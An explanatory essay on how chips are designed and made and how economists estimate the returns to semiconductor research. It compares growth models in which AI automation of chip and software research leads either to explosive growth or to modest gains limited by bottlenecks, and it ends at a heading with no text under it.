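# Semiconductor research productivity and growth forecasts under AI-driven chip design

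## How chips improve and how economists model research

Semiconductor research is the work of making computer chips better. It includes designing circuits, finding ways to manufacture smaller and faster transistors, and developing the machines and materials that chip factories use. Economists study the field because its record is long and unusually steady, with the number of transistors on a chip doubling roughly every two years for about half a century. They use that record and what companies spent to achieve it to estimate how much progress each increase in research produces. Some now put the estimate into growth models to forecast what would happen if AI did part of the research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors,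 and growth becomes infinite within six years. Judging a result like that requires knowing how chips improve and how economists model the effect of research on growth.

### From specification to finished chip

A chip begins as a specification of what it must do inside the phone, car or server that will use it. Engineers then describe the circuits, mostly in code, which software turns into a network of logic gates, the small groups of transistors that carry out elementary operations. Next, engineers verify the design by simulating the circuits to check that they give the right answers on time. They check again after each later change, because a mistake that reaches the factory is slow and costly to fix. In the layout stage, each gate gets a position on the silicon, and the wires between gates get their routes. Engineers drew all this by hand until the 1970s, according to *The Semiconductor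 Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021). Chips now hold billions of transistors, and engineers depend on design software, known as electronic design automation (EDA).

The finished layout goes as a set of files to a factory, which builds chips layer by layer on thin discs of silicon called wafers. For each layer, a machine lays down a film of material and coats it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and the light dissolves parts of the coating. Other machines etch the pattern into the film, strip off the remaining coating and polish the surface flat for the next layer. A chip may have dozens of layers. Machines then cut the wafer into separate chips, and each chip is tested and given outside connections and a protective case. The whole sequence takes more than 1,000 steps for many chips,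 according to Khan and colleagues.

Chip design produces the files that a factory works from, and a better design gets more computation out of the same transistors. Process technology is the factory's set of methods, and improving it makes the transistors smaller, faster or cheaper. Equipment research supplies the machines, and it can be very slow. Research on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which many advanced chips now require, began in the 1990s, and governments paid for it for decades before private industry took over, according to Palma, Varadarajan and colleagues (2022), in *The Growing Challenge of Semiconductor Design Leadership*. Different companies often do these kinds of work. Nvidia designs chips and owns no chip factory, while the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures chips that other firms design.

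Palma and colleagues estimate that design takes about half of the industry's research and development spending. An AI system that could do every design task and nothing else would therefore leave about half of that spending untouched. They also estimate that designing an advanced chip cost $29 million for the newest manufacturing process of 2006 and $542 million for that of 2020.

### Moore's law and the number of researchers

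Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, who first described such a trend in 1965. Economists write it as growth of 35 percent a year, which is a continuously compounded rate (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by two years). This is equivalent to an increase of about 41 percent over a full year.

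Moore's law describes only the results of research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures the effort by dividing the total research spending of the main chip and equipment companies by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the number of effective researchers. A company that spends $200 million when such workers earn $100,000 has 2,000 effective researchers, whether the money went to salaries or laboratory equipment. Between 1971 and 2014, the industry's number of effective researchers rose 18-fold, while transistor counts kept growing at about the same rate. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of effective researchers, therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year.

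Transistor counts don't capture some of what researchers achieved, such as getting more computation from the same transistors or reducing the power they draw. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that one could track performance per watt or the cost of computing instead, but they chose transistor counts because Moore's law was originally stated in those terms.

### The research equation

A fall of 6.8 percent a year makes chips look like a bad place to put researchers, and yet companies kept adding them. The puzzle goes away once one separates two reasons why productivity can fall: the technology may be getting harder to improve, or the number of researchers may simply be growing very fast. Economists separate them with an equation that Charles Jones, one of the four economists behind the chip estimate, introduced in 1995. Let S be the level of a technology, here the number of transistors on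 a chip, and let R be the number of effective researchers. In the form that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use, with the letters changed:

growth rate of S = θ × R^λ × S^(−β)

The constant θ (theta) only converts units. The exponent λ (lambda) is the parallelization penalty. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises growth by only 41 percent, because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) measures diminishing returns, meaning how much harder progress gets as the technology advances. Each time S doubles, the same researchers produce 13 percent less growth if β is 0.2 and 87.5 percent less if β is 3.

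If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing at the same rate forever. Many growth models relied on this assumption. Bloom and colleagues tested it using data on chips, crop yields, medicine and the accounts of listed companies, and found that research productivity was falling almost everywhere.

The two exponents combine into the number on which most forecasts depend. Balanced growth is growth at a constant rate. If S grows at a constant rate, the left side of the equation stays the same from year to year, so the right side must stay the same too, and R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as S^(−β) falls. Now R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and S^β grows at β times the growth rate of S. So

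λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of S

and, after dividing both sides by β,

growth rate of S = (λ / β) × growth rate of R = r × growth rate of R

The returns to research, r = λ/β, is the percentage growth in a technology that one percent growth in research effort sustains in the long run. Suppose effort grows 7 percent a year. If r is 5, roughly what the figures above imply for chips, the technology grows 35 percent a year. If r is 0.32, it grows about 2 percent. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023) uses a value close to the lower one, one third, for the economy as a whole. Chip research productivity fell fast because the industry's research effort grew so fast, even though diminishing returns were mild compared with other fields.

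How far a technology eventually gets depends on r, but how quickly it gets there also depends on λ. If chips have a λ of 1 and a β of 0.2, r is 5. If research effort then doubles overnight and keeps growing at 7 percent a year, progress jumps from 35 to 70 percent a year and drifts back toward 35. Chips eventually end up 32 times ahead of the old trend, a lead worth ten years of Moore's law, but after the first ten years the lead is only about eightfold. With a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, r is still 5 and the final lead is still 32-fold, but the lead after ten years is only about threefold. Economists who agree on r can therefore still disagree widely about the next decade.

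The easiest way to estimate r is to divide one growth rate by the other, as in the example. This works well when both rates have been steady for a long time but can be very inaccurate otherwise. Erdil and colleagues applied it to Stockfish, a chess program whose developers record their tests and the program's gains in strength. The number of tests had grown 23 percent a year and the program's efficiency 55 percent, which gives an r of 2.4, but a statistical fit to the detailed record gave about 0.8.

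### Researchers that run on chips

Balanced growth requires a research workforce that never stops growing, but a human workforce grows slowly. Companies can draw more people into a field for a while, as the chip industry did, but better chips and a richer economy do not increase the human population. AI researchers would be programs, and the number that can run at once depends on the number and quality of chips. Better chips would therefore allow more AI researchers, who would improve the chips further. Economists describe AI in this role as labor that accumulates, because society can use its output to build more AI, as it does to build more machines.

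Trammell and Korinek start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations a second. They calculate that if AI software were as capable and as efficient as the brain, the stock of Nvidia processors in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity had been doubling about every ten months. The figure depends heavily on both assumptions, and most of those processors do other work, so it is an upper bound on a workforce that does not yet exist in that form.

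The effect on the equation is simple to trace. Leave out the constant and keep the number of researchers fixed. The growth rate of S is then S^(−β), and the amount by which S rises per unit of time, written dS/dt, is the growth rate multiplied by S:

dS/dt = S^(1 − β)

If β is above zero, growth slows as the technology advances. At a β of 0.2 the growth rate has halved by the time chips are 32 times better. Now let AI do all the research, and let the number of AI researchers rise in proportion to S. The term R^λ, which was fixed, becomes S^λ:

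dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × S^λ = S^(1 + λ − β)

If λ is smaller than β, so that r is below 1, improvement still slows down, though less than it would with a fixed staff. If the two are equal, S grows at a constant rate with no new human researchers. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, growth is explosive, which means that its rate keeps rising until S reaches infinity in finite time in the model. For example, with λ at 1 and β at 0, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and S reaches infinity after four years.

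For chips, with λ at 1, β at 0.2 and a starting rate of 35 percent a year, the formula reaches infinity in about three and a half years. No real technology could do that, since factories take years to build and transistors can only shrink so far. An explosion in such a model means that growth speeds up until something outside the equation stops it.

Values typical of the whole economy lead to the opposite outcome. With λ at 1 and β at 3, the growth rate falls by three quarters each time S doubles. Trammell and Korinek conclude from an r of one third that automated research alone would not sustain exponential growth if production still needs people and the population is constant. If the population grows, automation raises the long-run growth rate from a third of the population's growth rate to half of it.

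A second feedback loop can lower the value of r needed for explosive growth. Better technology raises output, and people can invest part of the extra output in more machines, which produce more output and do more research. When Erdil and colleagues add this loop to the equation, growth explodes if r plus the exponent on capital in production exceeds 1. Economists commonly put that exponent at about a third, so the threshold for r drops from 1 to about two thirds.

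These cases assume that AI does all research. When AI does only part of it, forecasters use the automation share, f, the fraction of tasks in a sector that AI does instead of people. If f is 0.05, AI does one task in twenty. Better chips multiply the AI workers on that task, while human effort on the other nineteen grows as slowly as before.

Much of the dispute among forecasters is about which assumptions to use in this loop. They disagree about the size of r for chips, and so about how much automation the loop would need to sustain itself. They also disagree about how much output better chips add in the rest of the economy, which determines how much money comes back to pay for more chips and research. Other disagreements are over how many of a chip researcher's tasks AI can do, and whether the people on the remaining tasks would slow everyone else down. The available estimates of λ and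 β come from human researchers, and thousands of copies of one AI model might duplicate each other's work far more or far less than people do. Even forecasters who agree on all of this can differ over timing, because a better design adds nothing to the economy until factories make the chips and users install them.

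## The case that chip research is the strongest lever on growth

AI companies use their models to help develop the next ones, and much of the debate about runaway progress concerns this feedback loop in software. Davidson and colleagues modeled the loop together with chips, general research and the rest of the economy, and found that chips mattered most. In their calibration, automating a little over a fifth of chip research tasks, and nothing else, would make chip progress explosive. Automating a little over 13 percent of tasks in every sector would make the whole economy explosive. Both figures come from a short formula, and one input, the estimate that returns to research (r) are about 5 for chips, accounts for about two thirds of the result.

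### Sectors and feedback loops

In the model, people and machines produce final output, meaning all the goods and services the economy makes, and research improves the technologies behind that output. General research raises total factor productivity. Software research raises the amount of AI work that a given quantity of computing can do. Hardware research raises the quality of chips, defined as the number of calculations each chip performs. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) give this definition in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, an earlier set of slides on the model. They take the returns to hardware research from the record of Moore's law, so by hardware research they mean semiconductor research.

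AI enters as a second kind of worker:

AI labor = software quality × chip quality × number of chips

Doubling any one of the three doubles the number of AI workers, so a 1 percent improvement in software is worth exactly as much as a 1 percent improvement in chips. The only difference between the two fields is how hard each improvement is to get.

In each sector, AI does a fraction f of the tasks and people do the rest. The model multiplies the two kinds of labor in what economists call Cobb-Douglas form, people^(1−f) × AI^f. If f is 0.1, doubling AI labor raises the sector's effective labor by about 7 percent, and a thousandfold increase doubles it. This form assumes that enough AI labor on a tenth of the tasks can make up for a shortage of people on the rest. Critics of the result reject this assumption.

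Davidson and colleagues distinguish a technological feedback loop from an economic one. In the technological loop, AI labor does research that improves software and chips, which then provide more AI labor. In the economic loop, AI labor raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in more chips, which also provide more AI labor. General research belongs to the economic loop because it raises total factor productivity, and therefore the output available to invest in chips.

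Today's economy already has a weak version of the economic loop, which works through ordinary machines and weakens because each additional machine adds less than the one before. In the slides, Davidson and colleagues also let ordinary machines help with research, with an exponent of 0.1. Given the diminishing returns that Bloom and colleagues measured for the whole economy, growth would explode only if that exponent were above 2. An economy without AI is far from that threshold, which is consistent with the fairly steady growth of the last century.

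### Deriving the explosion condition

The condition comes from following one increase in AI labor around both loops. Suppose AI labor grows at a rate z while the number of people stays fixed. Effective labor in a sector then grows at f × z, because AI does only a fraction f of the work there. The returns to research, r, convert growth in research effort into long-run growth in a technology, so

growth of software = rS × fS × z

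growth of chip quality = rH × fH × z

growth of general technology = rA × fA × z

where the letters S, H and A stand for software, hardware and general research.

Output depends on general technology, on machines with an exponent alpha, and on labor with an exponent of 1 − alpha, which is the share of income that goes to workers. In the long run the stock of machines grows as fast as output. Putting that in and solving for output gives

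growth of output = fY × z + growth of general technology / (1 − alpha)

where fY is the automation share in final production. The division by 1 − alpha is there because a better technology also leads people to build more machines, which raise output again.

If people spend a constant share of output on chips, that spending grows as fast as output. AI labor is the product of software quality, chip quality and the number of chips, so its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of software, chip quality and output. Adding up the lines above, the first increase z comes back as

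z × (fY + fS rS + fH rH + fA rA / (1 − alpha))

Growth is explosive if the sum in brackets is greater than 1, because each 1% increase in AI labor then leads to a further increase of more than 1%. If the sum is below 1, each further increase is smaller than the last, and growth dies away if the population is fixed.

Davidson and colleagues derive the same condition another way in their slides. They assume that machines and chips wear out completely each period, which lets them eliminate both stocks by substitution and leaves one equation each for software, chip quality and general technology. Each technology's rate of change is then a product of powers of all three. They put the exponents in a matrix, a square table of numbers, and the system explodes if the matrix has an eigenvalue above 1. The eigenvalue measures how strongly a set of linked quantities feeds back on itself. With a single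 technology, it is the exponent 1 + λ − β from the equation for fully automated research.

The condition doesn't depend on the share of output spent on chips, the number of people in each sector, or the parallelization penalty λ. Doubling the share spent on chips doubles the number of AI workers once, but it doesn't change how much each later round returns. All three quantities still affect how long an explosion takes.

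### The calibration and the thresholds

Davidson and colleagues set the labor share, 1 − alpha, at 0.6, and take the returns to general research (0.32) and to chip research (5) from Bloom and colleagues. The 5 is the growth of transistor counts divided by the growth of the industry's research effort. For software they use about 1, which is the least certain of the three. With these values the condition becomes

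fY + fS + 5 fH + 0.53 fA > 1

Dividing 1 by the relevant coefficients gives the share of tasks that AI would have to do in each case.

| Sectors in which AI does a share f of the tasks | Sum | Threshold for f |
|---|---|---|
| Chip research only | 5 f | 20 percent |
| Chip and software research | 6 f | 17 percent |
| All three kinds of research | 6.53 f | 15 percent |
| Every sector, including final production | 7.53 f | 13 percent |
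| Software research only | f | 100 percent |
| Final production only | f | 100 percent |
| General research only | 0.53 f | none |

General research has no threshold because even complete automation would bring the sum to only about half of what an explosion needs. Software research alone reaches exactly the required sum when AI does all of it.

Automating one task in chip research contributes as much to growth as automating five in software research. A 1 percent increase in research effort sustains 5 percent growth in chip quality but only 1 percent growth in software efficiency (r = 1), and the same percentage improvement in either raises AI labor equally. Chip research has the advantage because its returns diminish more slowly. If λ is 1, each doubling of transistor counts has raised the research effort needed for the next percent of progress by only about 15 percent, whereas each doubling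 of software efficiency doubles it.

Hardware's lead over final production is also fivefold by this formula. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a 2026 column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues about the paper, puts the lead at about ten times. The calibrated condition gives a ratio near ten only for general research, where 5 divided by 0.53 is 9.4.

These weights apply to shares of a sector's tasks, and the sectors differ enormously in size. One percent of the tasks in final production is spread over shops, hospitals, building sites and offices, while one percent of the tasks in chip research is done by a small number of specialists at a few dozen companies. If the model is right, automating a small share of chip research tasks does as much for the feedback loop as automating five times that share of tasks across the whole economy.

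Chip research also accounts for most of the result when AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, contributing 5 of the 7.53 in that row of the table. If AI did 13 percent of the work in every sector except chip research, the sum would reach only 0.33, a third of the threshold. If chip research contributed 2 instead of 5, AI would need to do 22 percent of tasks in every sector, rather than 13 percent, to reach the threshold. If it contributed 1, AI would need to do 28 percent. These shares are still modest, so the model would predict explosive growth from partial automation even if Moore's law had been a much harder research problem, but chips would no longer stand out.

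### A chip explosion that leaves output unchanged

The 20 percent threshold for chip research applies to chip quality, not to economic growth. In the model, better chips raise output only by adding to AI labor, and output uses AI labor only in tasks that AI already does. If AI works only in chip research, final production uses only people, ordinary machines and general technology, as it does without AI. None of these depends on chips, so chip quality can go to infinity while GDP stays on its old path.

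The equation for the chip sector shows this in isolation. Hold software and the amount spent on chips fixed, let AI do a share f of chip research, and keep λ at 1 and β at 0.2. With H for chip quality relative to today, and a starting pace of 35 percent a year,

growth rate of H = 0.35 × H^(f − 0.2)

The equation doesn't include output. When f is exactly 0.2, the exponent is zero and a fixed human staff keeps Moore's law going forever. Above 0.2, growth accelerates and H reaches infinity after 1 / (0.35 × (f − 0.2)) years. That is 57 years if AI does 25 percent of chip research, 29 years at 30 percent and fewer than 10 at 50 percent.

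Automating any production changes the outcome in principle, because output then depends on AI labor, which is heading for infinity. In practice, if AI does only a small share of production tasks, growth in AI labor raises output very little. With general technology fixed, and once people have built the extra machines that become worthwhile, output rises in proportion to AI labor raised to the power fY, the share of production tasks that AI does. If that share is 1 percent, AI labor must grow by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30, to double output. At 5 percent it must grow about a millionfold, and at 13 percent about 200-fold.

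GDP forecasts therefore depend heavily on automation outside chip research, even though those sectors have little weight in the explosion threshold. The threshold shows which sector does most to start an explosion, but how much of it people would notice depends on the share of production that is automated. The model also leaves out ordinary uses of chips, such as in phones, servers and industrial machinery, where better chips can raise output without any AI.

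### Faster growth below the threshold

Automation raises long-run growth well before growth becomes explosive. With a growing human population, the effect can be worked out from the same equations. Let the number of people grow at a rate n and let AI do a share f of the tasks in every sector. Effective labor in each sector then grows at (1 − f) × n from people and f × z from AI. AI labor in turn grows 7.53 times as fast as effective labor, since 7.53 is the sum of the coefficients. Solving the two equations together, long-run output growth is larger than it would be without automation by a factor of

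(1 − f) / (1 − 7.53 f)

Long-run growth is multiplied by 1.5 when AI does 5 percent of tasks, 2.3 at 8 percent, 3.6 at 10 percent, 9 at 12 percent and more than 40 at 13 percent. Davidson and colleagues call the effect highly convex because the last few percentage points before the threshold matter far more than the first few. They estimate that long-run growth doubles when AI does 8 percent of tasks. The formula above, which includes only the four sectors and constant population growth, gives a little over 7 percent.

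The estimate that automating 8 percent of all tasks would double long-run growth assumes that the economy settles onto its new long-run path and that abundant AI can make up for scarce people, but it doesn't assume infinite growth. Like the explosion threshold, it depends on the returns to chip research. If those returns were 1 instead of 5, the same automation would raise long-run growth by about 28 percent.

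### How soon the model reaches a singularity

A forecast with dates needs initial growth rates as well as returns. Davidson and colleagues assume that hardware improves by 37 percent a year and software by 110 percent. The software figure fits a finding their column cites, that the training computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. Software efficiency has therefore roughly tripled each year, which is 110 percent growth when compounded continuously.

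If AI does 15 percent of the tasks in every sector, the simulated economy reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite, after about 16 years. At 20 percent it takes about 9. The paper's running text swaps these two dates, but the note to the figure must be correct, since more automation brings the date forward. Both shares are above the 13 percent threshold. Closer to the threshold, according to the column, a singularity may take many decades.

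The six-year simulation has AI doing all software research and 5 percent of the work elsewhere. Its sum is

1 × 1 + 0.05 × (1 + 5 + 0.53) = 1.33

The sum for 20 percent automation in every sector is higher, at 1.51, but that economy takes about three years longer. This is probably because software initially improves about three times as fast as chips, so fully automating software research feeds back quickly, while the chip feedback loop is strong but slow. An appendix to the paper contains a slower variant of the six-year simulation. In their column, Davidson and colleagues call the six-year figure an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calibration and say it leaves out bottlenecks.

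If r for software is 1, fully automating software research only reaches the threshold for explosive growth, so automating 5 percent of chip research, production and general research decides whether growth explodes. That 5 percent adds 0.33, of which chip research supplies 0.25. If r for software is 0.825, the value from the chess program Stockfish, software contributes 0.825, and automating 5 percent of production and general research brings the sum to 0.90. Also automating 5 percent of chip research raises it to 1.15. Chips therefore matter more to the forecast when the estimate for software is low.

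### The returns to software research

The value of about 1 for software comes from estimates that differ by more than a factor of four. The best data are for Stockfish, where Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of progress, enough to estimate λ and β separately at 0.39 and 0.48. Their estimate of r is a little more than one standard error (0.15) below the threshold of 1, so the data are weak evidence against explosive returns.

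They had much less data for four other fields. The output data for each was a single average growth rate, such as a doubling of efficiency every nine months for computer vision between 2012 and 2022. They measured research effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject. They started from a deliberately vague assumption that r could lie almost anywhere between 0.03 and 38, then updated it on that one observation.

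| Field | What improved | Central estimate of r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Computing time for a given playing strength | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming, which finds the best plan under fixed limits | Computing time | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | Computation needed for training | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, or training by reward | Amount of experience needed for training | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
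| SAT solvers, which test whether logical conditions are compatible | Computing time | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The range for chess in this table is the standard error converted to a 90 percent interval. The other ranges come from Erdil and colleagues, and all but one include 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarizes the group's own results, gives more weight to chess than to the other fields because the chess data are the best. It also explains why the figures for computer vision and reinforcement learning fit the model poorly. AI labor depends on how many AI workers a set of chips can run, and a method that reduces the compute needed for training may not reduce the compute needed to run the finished system.

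*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) extends the same objection to existing estimates for AI research as a whole, which use training efficiency. It also argues that these estimates come from years when computing power grew very fast, so some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have depended on the additional computing. That would make r for software look too high.

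Evidence from language models leaves the same question open. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI estimated r for these models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which Davidson and colleagues cite for a range of 1.2 to 1.8. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate was above 1 when they measured research effort by the number of published papers. They also tried a measure based on OpenAI. Between 2022 and 2025, its spending on computing grew at a continuous rate of about 130 percent a year and its staff at 85 percent, while software efficiency grew at 110 percent. With computing weighted at two thirds and staff at one third, research effort grew by 115 percent a year, and dividing 110 by 115 gives an r of about 0.96.

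Both measures miss ideas that came from outside, such as the computer vision techniques that language models borrowed and the academic research that OpenAI draws on. Ho and Whitfill think research effort probably grew more slowly in universities than in companies, so a broader count would give a higher r. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, the research organization where Davidson works, also puts r above 1, because software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown.

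Ho and Whitfill's more damaging point is that AI researchers developing software would need computing power to run experiments. If the number of AI researchers rises while computing power stays fixed, and computing accounts for two thirds of research effort, only the remaining third rises. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates by three, which puts all of them below 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that researchers might get around this limit by learning to predict large experiments from small ones, or by finding methods that need less computing.

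Dividing by three is right for a loop that runs on software alone. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, better chips and higher output also add computing power, which helps the experiments directly. In the six-year scenario, when AI labor grows by 1 percent, better chips and more spending on chips together contribute 0.33 percentage points of that growth, so computing for experiments grows by 0.33 percent. Software research effort rises by a third of 1 percent from the additional AI researchers and by two thirds of 0.33 percent from the additional computing, or 0.55 percent in total. With r for software at 1, this lowers the sum from 1.33 to 0.88, and growth no longer explodes. The sum would return to 1 if r were about 1.2, the bottom of the range that Davidson and colleagues cite.

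The low thresholds for partial automation depend little on r for software. Raising it from 0.83 to 1.8 lowers the share needed in every sector from 13.6 to 12 percent. Dropping software from the sum raises the share only to about 15 percent, as long as returns to chip research stay at 5.

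## The case that bottlenecks keep the effect small

Davidson and colleagues' thresholds assume that plentiful AI labor on some tasks can make up for a shortage of people on the others. Many growth economists reject that assumption. They think of production and research as sets of tasks that all have to get done, so the tasks that improve slowest, which they call weak links or bottlenecks, limit total output. On this view, chips could keep improving rapidly, as they have for half a century, while the economy grew at its usual rate.

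Charles Jones, a leading holder of this view, co-wrote the study by Bloom and colleagues that supplies the returns of 5 for chips. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that US income per person has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. The managing editor of the journal that published the essay version summarized it in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). That summary quotes the comparison most relevant to chips, that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

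Aghion, Jones and Jones brought the argument into the AI debate with *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), which models machines gradually taking over the tasks that produce goods and ideas. They stressed that bottlenecks may hold growth down, but they also found that growth can explode if AI takes over all of these tasks. The dispute is therefore mainly about partial automation, where Davidson and colleagues get their most striking results.

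### The elasticity of substitution

The disagreement comes down to the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists often write it as θ, which here has nothing to do with the unit constant in the research equation. Suppose AI does a share f of a sector's tasks and people do the rest, each spreading their labor evenly over their own tasks. The sector's effective labor is then

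effective labor = [f^(1/θ) × AI^((θ−1)/θ) + (1−f)^(1/θ) × people^((θ−1)/θ)]^(θ/(θ−1))

As θ approaches 1, this becomes the formula that Davidson and colleagues use, people^(1−f) × AI^f, apart from a constant. When θ is below 1, the exponent on AI labor is negative, so the AI term shrinks toward zero as AI labor grows. The human term stays where it was and puts a ceiling on the total. At a θ of 0.5 the formula simplifies to

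effective labor = 1 / (f²/AI + (1−f)²/people)

Speeding up chip design with AI is like speeding up one part of a journey. If a part that takes a fifth of the travel time becomes instantaneous, the journey still takes four fifths as long, so the average speed rises by only 25 percent.

For example, suppose AI does 20 percent of the tasks and people do the rest, with one unit of labor per task. Effective labor is 1 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 1. If AI labor then grows a thousandfold while the number of people stays fixed, effective labor rises to 1000^0.2, or almost 4, when θ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1. When θ is 0.5, it rises to 1 / (0.0002 + 0.8), or about 1.25.

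| θ | AI labor up tenfold | AI labor up a thousandfold | Unlimited AI labor | Eventual gain in chip quality from the thousandfold rise, if r is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 3.98 | no limit | 1,000-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 3-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.6-fold |

The last column applies the numbers to chip research. At a θ of 1, a thousandfold rise in AI labor eventually makes chips a thousand times better than they would have been, which supplies another thousandfold rise in AI labor. This puts the feedback loop exactly at its 20 percent threshold. At a θ of 0.5, the same rise makes chips only three times better, and the next round adds almost nothing because AI labor has already produced nearly all the improvement it can on those tasks.

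The explosion condition also changes when θ is below 1. Davidson and colleagues weight the returns to chip research by f, but the correct weight is then AI's share of research work, with each task valued by how much more of it would help. That share falls as AI labor becomes abundant. At a θ of 0.5, it starts at 20 percent, drops to 4.8 percent once AI labor has grown fivefold, and reaches 0.025 percent after a thousandfold rise. The chip term in the condition falls from 1 to 0.24 and then to almost nothing. A sector can therefore start at the threshold and drop below it just because AI labor has grown.

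### What past automation implies

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use the history of automation to study whether θ is below 1. They use official data on output, labor and capital for the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023, for agriculture over almost the same period, and for computers, motor vehicles, retail and software from 1987 to 2017. No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate, decade by decade, how far machines had taken over each one.

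Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. The share left to people shrank by about 1.7 percent a year in private business and by 4.2 percent a year in the computer industry. They also estimate that machines improve at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. They attribute most productivity growth to moving tasks from people to these faster-improving machines. If automation had stopped in 1950, and machines had kept improving only at the tasks they already did, the private business sector would have lost at least 87 percent of its later growth in total factor productivity.

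That history supports the weak-links view, but the estimates behind it depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgments. When Jones and Tonetti halve the measured pace of automation, the estimated gap between machine and human productivity growth in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3 rather than estimating it from these data. They chose 0.3 mainly because it was the average in a survey of studies on how easily capital replaces labor. More recent studies give 0.4 to 0.7, but they treat such figures as upper bounds on the elasticity between tasks, since firms that substitute capital for labor can also change which tasks machines do. They also cite the share of US private business income paid for the use of computers, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen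 to 3.0 percent, even as computing power multiplied. With an elasticity below 1, an input that becomes abundant earns a smaller share of income, so the fall fits the weak-links view. However, this evidence covers the whole economy, and the elasticity may be different inside a chip company.

Jones and Tonetti use the elasticity to ask what the economy would gain if AI became infinitely productive at a group of tasks that now account for a share s of output:

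gain in output = (1 / (1 − s))^(θ/(1−θ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by 2 percent if θ is 0.5 and by 0.9 percent if θ is 0.3. If AI took over all cognitive work, assumed to be half of labor income or a third of GDP, the gain would be 19 percent with θ at 0.3. Conversable Economist reports the same 19 percent from Charles Jones's essay, but there AI replaces half of all inputs, which fits the formula only if θ is about 0.2. The result is very sensitive to θ. If θ were 0.75, taking over a third of GDP would more than triple output.

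The formula also assumes that the people whose work AI has taken over do not move to the remaining tasks, and that nobody invests the extra income in more machines. Both changes would add to the gain, so the 19 percent measures an immediate effect and understates what the economy could reach once people had adjusted.

### Growth that accelerates slowly

For the longer run, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation raises output, part of the output pays for research, and research leads to more automation. In one version, machines throughout the economy improve relative to people at the rate seen in private business, 3.6 percentage points a year. In the other, they improve at the computer industry's rate, 9.5 points a year.

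With the private business rate, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. With the computer industry's rate, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless only people can do some essential tasks. Slides from Charles Jones's May 2026 talk show faster paths from a later version, including growth of 13 percent in the computer case. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about another of the talks, puts that figure in 2040 and gives the later version's elasticity as 0.2.

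Charles Jones concludes in his slides that growth could explode, "but slowly", so he differs less from Davidson and colleagues than the near-term numbers suggest. In Jones and Tonetti's model, as in theirs, growth explodes if a single sum exceeds 1. The sum is about 2 with the computer industry's rate and 0.95 with the private business rate. Even the lower value implies long-run growth of 19 percent a year, but the economy takes more than a century to approach that rate.

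Both simulations use an elasticity of 0.3, so they differ only because machines improve at different rates. Jones and Tonetti model a single research process for the whole economy, with returns of one third and no separate chip sector, so their model lacks the loop that contributes most to Davidson and colleagues' result. A slow path in their model therefore reflects low returns to research and slow machine improvement as well as weak links. Even in the computer setting, which Charles Jones's slides label "Moore's Law Everywhere", machines improve only 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, while transistor counts grow by 35 percent a year.

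The blogger at Bayesian Investor, who expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, objects that the elasticity will stop mattering once the remaining weak links no longer depend on human labor, which general-purpose robots could bring about around 2030. Other limits, such as energy, would then constrain growth. The data behind Jones and Tonetti's estimates end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Neither the economists' historical data nor the optimists' forecasts about robots can establish how long some tasks will still need human labor.

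### Bottlenecks inside research

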